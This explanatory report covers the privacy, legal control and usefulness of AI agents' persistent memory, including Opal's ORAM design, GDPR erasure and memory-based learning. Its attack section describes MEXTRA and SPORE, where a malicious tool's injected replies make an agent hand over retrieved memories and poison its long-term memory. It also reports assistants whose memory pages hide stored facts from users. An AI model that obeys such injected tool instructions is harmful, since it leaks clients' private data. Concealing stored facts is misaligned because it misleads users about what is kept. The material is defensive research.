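If the host stores each note as a separate encrypted record, it can't read the records, but it can log every time the enclave fetches one. This log is called the access pattern. After a few weeks, the host can see which records are always fetched together and guess that each group belongs to one client. A group that the agent reads on the 25th of every month probably belongs to a client with a payroll. If the agent reads one group twenty times in a week outside tax season, something has probably happened to that client.

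The host can learn more by planting a record. It emails the firm a question about insolvency and watches which new record the agent writes. Memory searches return records that resemble the request, so when the agent next fetches that record, it is probably dealing with an insolvency. The other records it fetches with it show which group is involved. To match the group to a client, the host can send an email that mentions the client and see which records the agent reads.

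According to *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026), this leak is nearly as revealing as the text of the request. Loading the whole store into the enclave for every request would prevent it, because the host would see the same thing each time. But with 524,000 entries, this would move 4.55 GiB of data per request.

### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which record a program wants without reading all of them. *TENNOR* (2026), a paper on private neural networks, credits it to the cryptographers Goldreich and Ostrovsky. Lecture notes from MIT assume that the data is already encrypted, which leaves only the access pattern to hide. Slightly simplified, the version that Kaviani and colleagues use works like this:

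1. The host's disk holds the encrypted records in a binary tree. Each node of the tree is a bucket with room for several records, and dummy records fill the gaps.
2. The enclave assigns each record to a random leaf and keeps it in a bucket somewhere between the root and that leaf. Only the enclave has the table of assignments.
3. To read a record, the enclave looks up its leaf and reads a fixed number of blocks along the path. Most of them are dummies or unrelated records.
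4. The enclave then assigns the record to a new random leaf and later writes it back, freshly encrypted, on the new path.

The host sees two reads, each along a random path, whether the agent reads the bakery's note twice or reads the bakery's note and then the florist's. Doubling the number of records makes the path one level longer, so the work needed for each read grows with the logarithm of the store's size. If the store becomes a thousand times larger, the path grows by about ten levels.

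The number of reads can still leak information. Many memory systems follow links, for example from the bakery to its oven supplier and from the supplier to an invoice, and stop when they have found enough. The host can therefore distinguish a question that takes six reads from one that takes two. Padding every question to the largest number of reads would hide the difference but make all of them slow.

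### One question and one new memory in Opal

Kaviani and colleagues' system, Opal, follows links only inside the enclave. It keeps a knowledge graph there that records the participants, time and project of each email, meeting or document. The graph contains none of the text, so it fits in enclave memory. Opal also keeps a compressed search index there, made from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts have similar lists. Opal keeps the full embeddings and the text, cut into 50-word chunks, in two ORAM stores on the host's disk.

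Suppose an accountant asks what the bakery's owner wrote about the ovens last Monday.

1. Her computer sends the question to Opal's controller, which runs in an enclave, along with the firm's secret key and a counter.
2. A language model in another enclave turns the question into filters: the owner's name and Monday's date.
3. The controller uses the graph to find the chunks that fit. If there are too few, it loosens the filters.
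4. A third enclave computes the question's embedding, and the controller compares it with the compressed embeddings of those chunks.
5. The controller fetches 200 full embeddings from the first store and ranks the candidates again.
6. It fetches the text of the best ten chunks from the second store.
7. The language model writes an answer from those ten chunks.

Every question causes one batch of 200 reads and one batch of 10, whatever its subject. The filters change which records the controller considers, but not how many it fetches.

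Next, the florist emails that it has changed its year-end. The firm's computer cuts the email into chunks and sends them to the controller. For each chunk, the controller adds the sender and date to the graph, gets an embedding, updates the index, and writes the embedding and the text to their stores. After every fifth addition, the language model summarises recent chunks, and Opal stores the summary as another memory. The host can tell that the firm added something instead of asking a question, but not what it added.

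### Maintenance without extra reads

A fixed-size store has to delete old records and repair its index as the contents change. If Opal used separate reads for this maintenance, the host could tell when the agent had been busy. Instead, Opal maintains the unrelated records that each ORAM read already brings into the enclave. The enclave deletes any that have expired and corrects any outdated index positions. Kaviani and colleagues call this "oblivious dreaming".

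They set a record's lifetime, counted in operations, with this formula:

lifetime = N / (w × c × η), where η = 1 + (1 − w) × ln K

N is the number of records the store should hold, w is the share of operations that add something, c is the average number of chunks per item, and K is the number of chunks sent to the language model. The factor η shortens the lifetime because a question that fetches a record restarts the record's countdown to expiry. With K = 10 and invented values of N = 300,000, w = 0.9 and c = 1.5, a record expires after about 181,000 operations. The formula uses no private information, so the lifetime reveals none.

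Kaviani and colleagues chose a record lifetime of about a year, which suits personal email better than tax work. The note about the bakery's ovens, which the agent needs only for the annual return, could expire just before the next return is due. Expired records also stay on the disk until a read happens to pick them up, which could be a problem if the firm must legally delete something by a certain date.

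### When the host puts back an old disk

Encryption doesn't stop the host from replacing the disk's contents with last week's copy, which could bring back false bank details that the firm had removed. Opal detects this with the counter, which goes up with every request. After each request, the controller computes a hash covering everything in each store and saves this record:

R = (counter, hash₁, hash₂, tag)

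The tag is a code that only someone with the firm's key can compute from the other three values. If the host restores Monday's disk on Friday, the record has Monday's counter, so the controller stops.

The controller's own data has weaker protection. Opal saves the graph and the index to disk only when it removes a customer from enclave memory, so a crash can lose any changes since the last save. The three accountants' computers also have to agree on the counter, a problem Kaviani and colleagues leave open. The check would also reject a restore the firm wanted, such as going back to Monday's memory after an attack, unless the designers added an authorised way to do it.

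### Accuracy, speed and cost

Kaviani and colleagues generated a year of one person's emails, messages, meetings and documents, about 190,000 items, with 1,300 questions, because real personal data is too sensitive to collect on this scale. Using Google's models, Opal found text containing the right answer for 60.5% of the questions, about 13 percentage points more than semantic search, which compares only embeddings. The gain was largest for questions about a particular person or time. Graphiti, an unprotected memory system, reached 56.9%. Opal's privacy protections therefore didn't reduce accuracy in this test, but a tax agent that missed the right note for four questions in ten would still need close supervision.

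The table compares Opal with two versions that the researchers built for the purpose. One loads the whole encrypted store into the enclave for every request, and the other has no encryption or ORAM.

| Measure | Opal | Whole store loaded each time | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a question | 2.32 s | 6.78 s | 1.48 s |
| Time to add a memory | 0.94 s | 8.51 s | about 0.5 s |
| Users per enclave | 1,932 | 67 | not reported |
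| Yearly infrastructure cost for a million users | $1.40 million | $21.13 million | not reported |
| The same, including the models | $5.21 million | $24.93 million | not reported |

Opal has 29 times the throughput of a secure baseline that loads the whole store, at one-fifteenth the infrastructure cost. With model costs included, it costs about a fifth as much as the baseline. The throughput figure mostly reflects additions, because the simulated user adds about 200 chunks for every question. For questions alone, Opal's throughput is 13 times higher. A hosting company would probably care more that a question takes 57% longer with Opal than with no protection. At about $5 per user a year, cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

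In a three-year simulation, Opal was about as accurate with delayed index repairs (50.6%) as with immediate ones (50.5%). Accuracy was about 7 points lower than when keeping all three years of data, mostly because Opal had deleted the old records.

### What Opal's proof assumes

Kaviani and colleagues prove that an attacker who chooses two equally large datasets and watches Opal work with one of them can do almost no better than guess which one. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) notes that the proof relies on guarantees from Compass, an earlier system for private search.

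The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the enclave. According to *TENNOR*, access patterns can leak through reads of outside storage, reads inside an enclave, and competition for shared hardware. Opal hides only the first. It ran on Intel's TDX, so a host with a tool like TDXRay might be able to watch the controller search its graph. Outsiders also find it hard to check the hardware. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes how a lack of public documentation hampered an attempt to reverse-engineer NVIDIA's confidential mode.

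Opal doesn't hide who is using it or when, and the host can still refuse to run it. Two of the paper's five authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company offers an assistant that stores personal data. The paper reports that an unnamed major AI provider is considering Opal for a service with millions of users. It leaves tests with real users to future work.

### Keeping the memory on the firm's own devices

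The accountancy could keep its notes on its own computers and send only the relevant ones with each request, leaving the host no stored memory to watch. Kaviani and colleagues briefly argue against this on grounds of capacity, durability and use across several devices, but they are promoting a rival design.

Their capacity argument is weak for text, since their own store of 524,000 entries takes up 4.55 GiB and fits on a phone, but it is stronger for someone who records audio and video all day. Durability is a real problem because the agent's memory is lost if the laptop is stolen, but an encrypted nightly backup would solve most of it. A backup copies everything at once, so it doesn't show the host which notes the agent used. Sharing is harder to solve because the three accountants and their agent all need the same notes, including at night. The firm would need a small, always-on server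 and someone to maintain it.

The selected notes still have to reach a model. If the firm's hardware can't run a good enough one, the firm could use a private model service such as Apple's or Google's. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) promises that Google's service gives the same privacy assurances as processing on the device. For a small firm that stores mostly text, local storage and a private model service seem simpler than Opal. A company serving millions of people who each use several devices has more reason to use something like Opal.

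### Memories that the agent hands over

An agent can still disclose what it retrieves from memory, even if the store is private or local. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes MEXTRA, an attack carried out by another user of the agent. The agent stores past requests and puts the most similar ones into its context as examples. The attacker claims to have lost those examples and asks for them in a form that fits the agent's normal work. A shopping agent, for instance, types them into a website's search box.

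The researchers tested two agents running GPT-4o, each with 200 stored requests. Thirty messages extracted 50 requests from a medical-records agent and 26 from a shopping agent. The attack worked better when the agent retrieved more records at a time, and when it compared the wording of requests instead of their meaning. These agents kept all users' requests in one memory, so giving each user a separate memory would block the attack. At the accountancy, the florist couldn't get the bakery's information from the agent, provided the agent used only the florist's memory when talking to the florist.

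*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SPORE, an attack that got around such separation with a malicious tool. Suppose the accountancy's agent uses an online currency converter that an attacker controls. The converter's first reply tells the agent to call it again and include its conversation history. Each later reply contains only a phrase on some topic. The harness automatically searches memory for notes similar to the latest reply, and the agent sends them to the converter. The attacker then picks a topic far from everything the converter has already received. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the converter sends an instruction that restarts the process later. The agent may save this instruction to its long-term memory, which is a form of memory poisoning.

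Gao and colleagues tested SPORE on 200 records of medical conversations, using an agent that ran GPT-5-mini.

- When users called the tool as often as the attacker needed, SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records. The best earlier attack, adapted to work through a tool, got 30.0%.
- With only 20 calls by users, each followed by ordinary questions in the same session, it extracted 47.0%.
- With one call and an instruction saved to long-term memory, it extracted 76.5% over the next 200 questions. Those questions resembled the saved text, which made the harness more likely to retrieve it. With less similar questions, the rate was 42.0%.

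On two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, the rates ranged from 29.5% to 67.5%. Defences that rely on a language model helped only partly. In the test with unlimited calls, SPORE still extracted 54.0% of the records when another model filtered the tool's replies, and 32.5% when the system prompt forbade sending private data. Gao and colleagues recommend limiting which memories each tool can receive. Opal wouldn't stop SPORE by itself, because the agent retrieves the notes in the normal way and then passes them to the tool. A stricter harness could stop it. For example, a currency converter needs only an amount and two currency codes, so the harness can reject a call that contains anything else.

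The company that runs the model also receives memories whenever the harness puts them into a prompt. *PROMPTPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) describes a way to disguise prompts before they leave the user's computer. A small local model finds the sensitive details and removes them, makes them vaguer, replaces them or adds a decoy. For example, if someone asks for a therapist, the program adds a request for a dentist, then deletes the part about dentists from the answer. PromptPET used decoys for about 85% of the details.

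GPT-4.1 simulated a provider trying to build an advertising profile of the user from 2,182 real prompts. On scales from 0 to 1, PromptPET raised the privacy score from 0.21 to about 0.78 and lowered the usefulness of the answers from 0.90 to 0.75. Both scores were above the midpoint for 73.8% of the prompts. For 17.5%, the answer was useful but the privacy score was low. Disguising a prompt added a median of 11.6 seconds.

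Yang and Iqbal tested single prompts and didn't consider a provider that compares a user's prompts over time. An agent with persistent memory sends the same facts repeatedly while the decoys change, so a provider that compared its prompts could probably work out which facts are real. Decoys also do little for confidentiality, because the true detail stays in the prompt. If the accountancy's agent asked about a client's debts with decoys, the provider would still receive the real figures.

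## Who controls an agent's memory, in law and in practice?

Control over an agent's memory includes the power to read, move, change and delete it. Encryption can stop a hosting company from reading the agent's notes, but the company may still be able to delete them, restore an old copy or keep them after the customer leaves. Control also depends on who holds the data in readable form, because a court can compel them to hand it over.

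The table compares four arrangements the accountancy could use. With customer-held keys, the provider stores encrypted notes and the firm releases the key only while the agent is working. With enclave storage, the notes are on the host's disk, but only attested software can decrypt them. Self-hosting here means running a machine in the firm's own office.

| Power | Provider holds the memory | Customer holds the keys | Enclave storage | Self-hosting |
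|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Provider and customer | Customer, and the provider while it has the key | Customer, if the hardware works as promised | Customer |
| Move | Customer gets whatever the export function includes | Customer can decrypt any copy it obtains | Customer, if the enclave's software can export | Customer copies the files |
| Delete | Provider, when the customer asks | Customer destroys the key | Customer destroys the key | Customer, who also has to find the backups |
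| Change | Provider, customer and agent | Customer and agent, though the provider can restore old copies | Customer and agent; a counter can expose old copies | Customer and agent |
| Compelled disclosure | Provider can hand over readable notes | Provider has only encrypted notes, but a court can order the customer to decrypt them | Same as with customer-held keys | The order has to go to the customer |

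In all four arrangements, an outside company that runs the model can read any notes in the prompt, unless it runs the model in an enclave.

The customer never has sole power to change the memory, because the agent also writes to it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants in June and July using invented users. These users had 83 personal attributes, such as age and health history, and only wanted help with a task. When the conversations included pasted text with phrases like "remember this", the share of attributes stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude.

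Users may not be able to read everything an assistant remembers, either. When asked directly, the assistants revealed an average of 21 percentage points more of the attributes than their memory pages displayed. After ordinary conversations, Gemini's and Copilot's memory pages displayed none of the attributes, but both assistants answered questions about roughly a third of them. Claude had no such gap between its memory page and its answers.

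### Why the server's location doesn't settle whose law applies

Suppose a US company offers to keep the accountancy's files in its Dublin data centre. Irish courts have jurisdiction over the data centre, but US courts may also be able to order the company to hand over the files.

Microsoft once fought a US warrant for emails it had stored in Ireland. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the US government's lawyers, Wall, Blanco and colleagues, asked the Supreme Court whether a US provider had to hand over emails it controlled but had chosen to store abroad. Congress settled the question in 2018, before the court ruled, by passing the CLOUD Act. The rule, in GovInfo's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, covers any customer data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States. The government still needs legal authority,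 such as a warrant or a court order.

Two EU laws restrict foreign demands for data. Under Article 48 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though the regulation allows transfers on other grounds. Article 32 of the *Data Act* (2023) requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with European law. Neither rule cancels a provider's duties under US law, so the company with the Dublin data centre could face contradictory demands.

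If only the customer holds the keys, the provider can hand over the notes only in encrypted form. But many "customer-managed" keys stay in the provider's cloud, where its software can use them whenever the agent runs. In that case, a court might well find that the provider still controls the readable notes. Choosing a European company with no US business removes most of the US claim, but that company's government can still compel it to hand over the notes.

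The GDPR also applies beyond the EU's borders. It covers organisations established in the EU, wherever their servers are, and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, so a British accountancy's clients have much the same rights. The Data Act, however, only protects customers in the EU.

### Who has to answer the client

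The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and has to follow its instructions. The accountancy decides what its agent does with clients' tax papers, so it is the controller and its hosting company is a processor. When the accountancy runs the bakery's payroll on the bakery's instructions, it is probably a processor. A bakery employee who wants something erased should then ask the bakery. The agent is neither a controller nor a processor, because only people and organisations can have these roles.

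A processor that uses the notes for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes a controller for that use, so the accountancy should check what its contract with the model company allows. When someone chats with a consumer assistant directly, the provider is normally the controller and has to answer the user's requests about their data.

A client who is a private person or a sole trader has these rights against the accountancy:

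- Access: the client can get a copy of their personal data, with an explanation of where it came from, what the firm uses it for and who receives it. This includes personal facts that the agent inferred.
- Rectification: the client can have inaccurate data corrected.
- Erasure: the client can have data deleted if, for example, the firm no longer needs it. The firm can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.
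- Portability: the client can take certain data away in a machine-readable format, or have it sent directly to another firm where that is technically feasible.

The firm has a month to reply, according to *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of these articles with the official commentary. The deadline is easier to meet if the agent keeps each client's notes in a separate file. If one MEMORY.md holds the notes on eighty clients, someone has to remove everyone else's details before sending a client a copy.

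The right to data portability is narrower than the right of access. It covers only data that the person "has provided", according to GDPR.eu's *Art. 20 GDPR Right to data portability*, and only when the firm processes the data by automated means and relies on the client's consent or a contract. A departing client could take their receipts in a format that the next accountant's software can load, but the right probably doesn't cover the agent's conclusion that this client always sends papers late. The client can still see that conclusion through an access request, but the firm doesn't have to supply it in a form that another agent can use.

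### The florist leaves

The florist's owner is a sole trader. In spring she wrote to the accountancy that she had been seriously ill and would send her receipts late. In November she moves to another accountant and asks the accountancy to erase everything about her, including the illness.

The firm starts with her original files. Tax law may require it to keep her receipts for several years, in which case it can refuse to erase them until that period ends. The letter about her illness is harder to justify keeping, unless the firm used it to ask the tax authority for more time and may need to prove that. The firm should store whatever it keeps in an archive that the agent can't search, because a duty to retain a document doesn't justify continuing to use it.

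The agent also wrote a summary of the letter, "Florist: owner ill until May, expect late papers," which remains after the letter is deleted. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found in its tests that deleting only the original record left as much of the secret in the summaries as deleting nothing. Three remedies worked equally well: deleting the summary, rewriting it from the remaining records, and replacing it with a note that something had been removed. The firm has no tax-law reason to keep the summary, so it can delete it.

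The search index contains an embedding of the letter and probably another of the summary. Someone who obtains an embedding can recover much of the text. Many databases only mark a deleted embedding as unavailable and leave its numbers in the file. To erase the embedding, the firm has to rebuild the index or use software that removes the entry from the file.

The agent may also have learned a general lesson, such as "When a client is ill, ask the tax office for more time before the deadline." If nobody can connect this lesson to the florist, it is no longer personal data and the firm can keep it. A version that says "a florist" instead of "a client" still identifies her, because she is the firm's only florist. A person has to make this judgement, since a search for her name would miss both versions.

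The nightly snapshots contain all of these copies. Editing dozens of disk images is impractical, so the firm could let the snapshots expire on a fixed schedule and keep a list of erasures to repeat after any restore. To avoid creating another record of her illness, the list should identify the deleted items without repeating their contents.

The erasure request stops at the trained weights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces a request through much the same stages, and also through caches and activity logs. It concludes that nobody should train on such data. If a provider already has, the only remedy it reports regulators accepting is to filter the model's output. Draft guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which Jarin and colleagues quote, acknowledges that erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. The accountancy doesn't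 train models, but the company that provides its model might.

Finally, the GDPR requires the firm to tell everyone it disclosed the data to that the data has been erased, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the agent mentioned the illness in an email to the tax authority, the firm can't delete the authority's copy, and the authority may have its own legal reason to keep it.

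### Does the delete button work?

People who use a commercial assistant can't trace copies of their data themselves. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately. A user who clears only the memory page may leave the same fact in an old conversation.

Jarin and colleagues deleted everything the five assistants allowed them to delete, then asked about the invented people again. After ordinary conversations, the share of direct questions whose answers revealed an attribute fell from 10.3% to zero on Gemini and from 10.1% to 0.6% on Claude, but only from 35.0% to 26.7% on ChatGPT and from 24.8% to 23.8% on Copilot. The pre-deletion figures are for saved memory alone, with chat history switched off. Replika, a companion app, still revealed an attribute 13.4% of the time after deletion.

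These figures are rough because the study used only two invented people. Some answers may also have been lucky guesses, since an attribute like relationship status has few possible values. But ChatGPT still revealed a history of ulcerative colitis, which is unlikely to have been a guess. Oddly, Copilot's rate fell to 1.9% after the conversations with pasted "remember" phrases. An outside test can't identify where the surviving facts were stored, so it is hard to tell whether Copilot's deletion or the measurement is unreliable.

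### Destroying the key

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, present a system called Linera that can erase copies without finding them. It works like this:

1. A master key generates a separate key for each original message or document.
2. When the agent writes a note, Linera records everything in the model's context as the note's parents. It computes the note's key from the parents' keys and a further value from the master key.
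3. To forget a message, Linera changes the master key so that it can still generate every other message's key but not this one.
4. Nobody can now compute the key of any note derived from the message, so every encrypted copy is unreadable, including those in backups.

Ameur and colleagues had language models write memories from ten long test conversations containing planted secrets. They then simulated an attacker who had every stored file and the current keys. With the largest model, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion. Giving each memory its own unrelated key barely helped, because the attacker could still read 67 of the secrets in summaries and other derived notes. The attacker recovered none of the secrets with Linera.

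The cost is that Linera also destroys notes that never mentioned the secret, if the secret was in the context when the agent wrote them. If the user forgets a random share p of the messages, a note written from f messages survives with a probability of roughly:

(1 − p)ᶠ

If each message has a 1% chance of being forgotten, a summary of 100 messages has about a 37% chance of surviving, and a note written from four messages has a 96% chance. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked through four messages at a time. The agent can rewrite lost notes from the surviving messages, but this takes more model calls. This is another reason for the accountancy to keep its clients separate, because if the agent drafts one weekly summary for all eighty, forgetting the florist would erase the whole summary.

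Linera's guarantee also fails if anyone has kept the master key from before the deletion. One of the accountancy's old snapshots could contain that key and make the florist's notes readable again, so the firm would have to exclude the key from its ordinary backups. It would still need a spare copy elsewhere, because losing the key would destroy the agent's entire memory, and it would have to replace that copy after every erasure.

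### What nobody can yet certify

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, which reviews work published up to 10 November 2026, finds that three kinds of erasure "remain uncertified" when done at the same time in long-running agents: physically removing data from storage, cleaning up everything derived from it, and removing its influence from trained weights.

Most tests measure whether an agent still uses a fact. Reglos, a system covered by the review, marks a fact as withdrawn and instructs the model not to use it. A test can show that the model follows this instruction, but the fact may still be in a summary or a backup.

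Cleaning up derived notes works when the records are complete. In one benchmark, which used simulated histories with every step logged, deleting only the source left the fact recoverable in 73.5% of cases, while deleting every recorded descendant brought this to zero. In the review's own small experiment, a search for descendants missed 79.0% of them when half the log was missing in continuous blocks, and 36.9% when half was missing at random. Continuous gaps seem more likely in practice. For instance, the accountancy might have switched on logging in June, after the agent had summarised the florist's letter.

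A mathematical method can certify that data has been removed from a model's weights, but only if the training problem has a single best solution, which is not the case for large language models. Cryptographic proofs can show that a provider ran an agreed deletion procedure, but not that the procedure removed every trace of the data. Removal can also create a new leak, because someone who can query the model before and after may work out from the differences whose data was removed.

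The firm should therefore tell the florist which files and notes it deleted, what it kept and why, and when the last snapshot will expire, but it can't honestly promise that no trace exists anywhere.

### When a court forbids deletion

A provider that can delete data may still be legally required to keep it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of them. The publishers tried again, arguing that users had deleted a significant number of conversations. On 13 May, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, all output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require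 it.

In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order, which suspended deletions for all users. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The two sides later agreed to end the order, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved their terms in October 2025 (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted logs had ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. It still has to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also has to keep preserving logs from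 accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever their users are. The regional exception depends on where a request was made, and the agreement doesn't mention where the servers are.

In January 2026 Stein upheld an order to give the plaintiffs 20 million logged conversations as evidence, with identifying details removed. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules sufficient protection. He also noted that users had submitted their conversations voluntarily. That last point fits the accountancy's clients badly, because if an accountant pastes the florist's letter into ChatGPT, the florist hasn't volunteered anything to OpenAI.

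In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers then asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. In August, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

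The preservation order covered output logs and didn't mention saved memories, but a future order could include them. Self-hosting would keep the accountancy's stored notes out of a lawsuit against its provider, but a court could still order the firm to preserve them if the firm were itself a party to a lawsuit.

### Taking the memory elsewhere

Under the EU Data Act, a customer can move from its provider to another one or to its own machines. The law firm Bird & Bird reads these switching rules as covering hosted software as well as rented servers (*EU Data Act*, 2025), so they probably apply to a hosted agent. The contract can require at most two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. If the provider can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible, it can take up to seven months. Providers may charge for the switch at cost until 12 January 2027,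 and generally can't charge for it after that.

The Data Act's definition of "exportable data", which is the important one for an agent's memory, includes data that the customer's use of the service generates or helps to generate. An agent's notes about eighty clients seem to fit, which would give the accountancy more than GDPR portability gives the florist. But Loyens & Loeff, another law firm, points to an exemption for data about the provider's internal workings where exporting it could expose trade secrets. A provider might argue that this exemption covers its ranking scores or the structure of its memory graph.

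These rules may change. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) sets out amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, so the accountancy should check the current text before it signs a long contract.

Yang and Iqbal observe that recent systems increasingly let users import and export memory, which makes it a portable asset. Plain statements transfer best, because a sentence like "The bakery writes off its ovens over eight years" means the same to any model. Embeddings don't transfer between different embedding models, because each represents meaning differently, but the new system can compute fresh ones from the text. Saved procedures may refer to tools that the new agent lacks. Schedules, approval rules and connections to the mail server belong to the old harness, so somebody has to set them up again.

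If an export contains only the entries on the memory page, it also omits anything the assistant has stored that the user can't see, and Jarin and colleagues' results suggest that this can be a lot. Errors are transferred along with facts, so the accountancy should move each note's source and date with its text, and check anything involving payments before the new agent uses it.

Moving the memory to a new provider means copying it, so until the old provider deletes its copy, both companies can read it and receive court orders for it. The Data Act requires the contract to guarantee erasure after the switch, but the customer can do little to check that it happened.

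Portability reduces dependence on a provider, mainly because the firm doesn't have to teach a new agent everything again. It doesn't carry over the old model's habits, such as how it interprets a vague instruction, and staff who have learned to work around that model's mistakes still have to adjust. To test its dependence, a firm could export the agent's notes once a year and have a rival agent draft a few old returns from them.

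### The case for leaving it with the provider

A provider keeps backups in more than one place, installs security updates promptly and makes the same notes available on every device, all of which a small firm does badly. It can also check the notes for signs that an attacker has hijacked an agent, unless they are encrypted with a key it doesn't hold. Central storage can help with erasure too, because a company whose software writes every note can record which notes came from which others. Three accountants with copies on their laptops would struggle to reconstruct that record.

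Yang and Iqbal counter that providers have other incentives, since a profile that makes an assistant more helpful is also useful for advertising. Users can't check whether a provider follows its privacy policy, and providers may retain conversations for human review or safety checks after a user deletes them. Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators apply existing access and deletion rights to long-term memory, require providers to disclose everything that can influence an agent's later behaviour, and encourage them to leave memory off until the user switches it on.

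Except for abuse detection, the advantages of central storage don't require the provider to hold the only copy or the only key. Encrypted backups can go to a provider that never sees the contents, and lineage records work just as well on the firm's own server. For someone who uses an assistant on a phone and doesn't want to run a server, provider-held memory with complete export and reliable deletion is probably the better choice. The accountancy has more reason to keep control, since its clients hold it responsible for their data and didn't choose its provider.

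## Does persistent memory make agents better at their work?

The accountancy's work on keys, exports and deletion is worthwhile only if an agent with a year of notes performs better than one that starts fresh. Memory helps a great deal when a task depends on a fact the model can't otherwise know. It improves an agent's skills less reliably, and in some tests it makes the agent perform worse.

### Changing the notes or changing the weights

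An agent can learn in two ways. The harness can change the stored text that the model reads, or further training can change the model's weights.

| | Stored memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A new note can take effect in the next session | Somebody has to collect examples, train the model and test the result |
| Reversibility | The owner deletes the note and anything the agent derived from it | The owner can go back to the old weights, but can't easily remove one lesson from the new ones |
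| Inspectability | A person can read the note, though not predict exactly how the model will use it | Nobody can read a lesson off the numbers |
| Separation between users | Each client can have a separate file | Everyone who uses the weights gets the same lessons, unless the provider trains a separate set for each customer |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, favour stored text for similar reasons and add that it is generally cheaper than training, but they argue this case without measuring it. A lesson trained into the weights, however, takes up no room in the context and doesn't have to be searched for. Stored memory is clearly the better choice for facts about eighty clients that change every year, while a general skill such as reading faded receipts probably belongs in the weights.

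### From an attempt to a lesson

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, distinguishes three levels. Storage only keeps the record of an attempt, such as the transcript of the bakery's sales tax return. Reflection adds a correction, such as a note that the agent counted a refund twice. Experience compares many records and extracts a rule, such as "match every refund to its original sale before adding up".

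Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a system that produces such rules automatically:

1. The harness records the agent's reasoning and actions during a task.
2. A language model reads the record and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
3. A model distils the record into a few short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. A success yields a strategy and a failure yields a warning.
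4. When a new task arrives, the system searches for similar past tasks and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

The table gives success rates (%) on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified, where they fix software bugs.

| Model | WebArena: no memory | WebArena: ReasoningBank | SWE-bench: no memory | SWE-bench: ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 |
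| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 | not reported | not reported |

The agents also needed fewer steps. On the shopping tasks, lessons from successes alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 39.0% to 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%.

The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on those tasks, but the results hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. That is encouraging for website tasks, where the record often shows whether an attempt worked. A tax return with an expense in the wrong category looks much like a correct one, so a judge at the accountancy might do worse than 70%, and an accountant's corrections would be a better signal.

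### A playbook of separate entries

ACE, a system by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, keeps its lessons in a "playbook" of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model attempts the task, a second extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole playbook.

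On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other apps, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when ACE had access to correct answers while learning. Without the answers, the average still reached 57.2%, because an app usually shows whether a command has worked.

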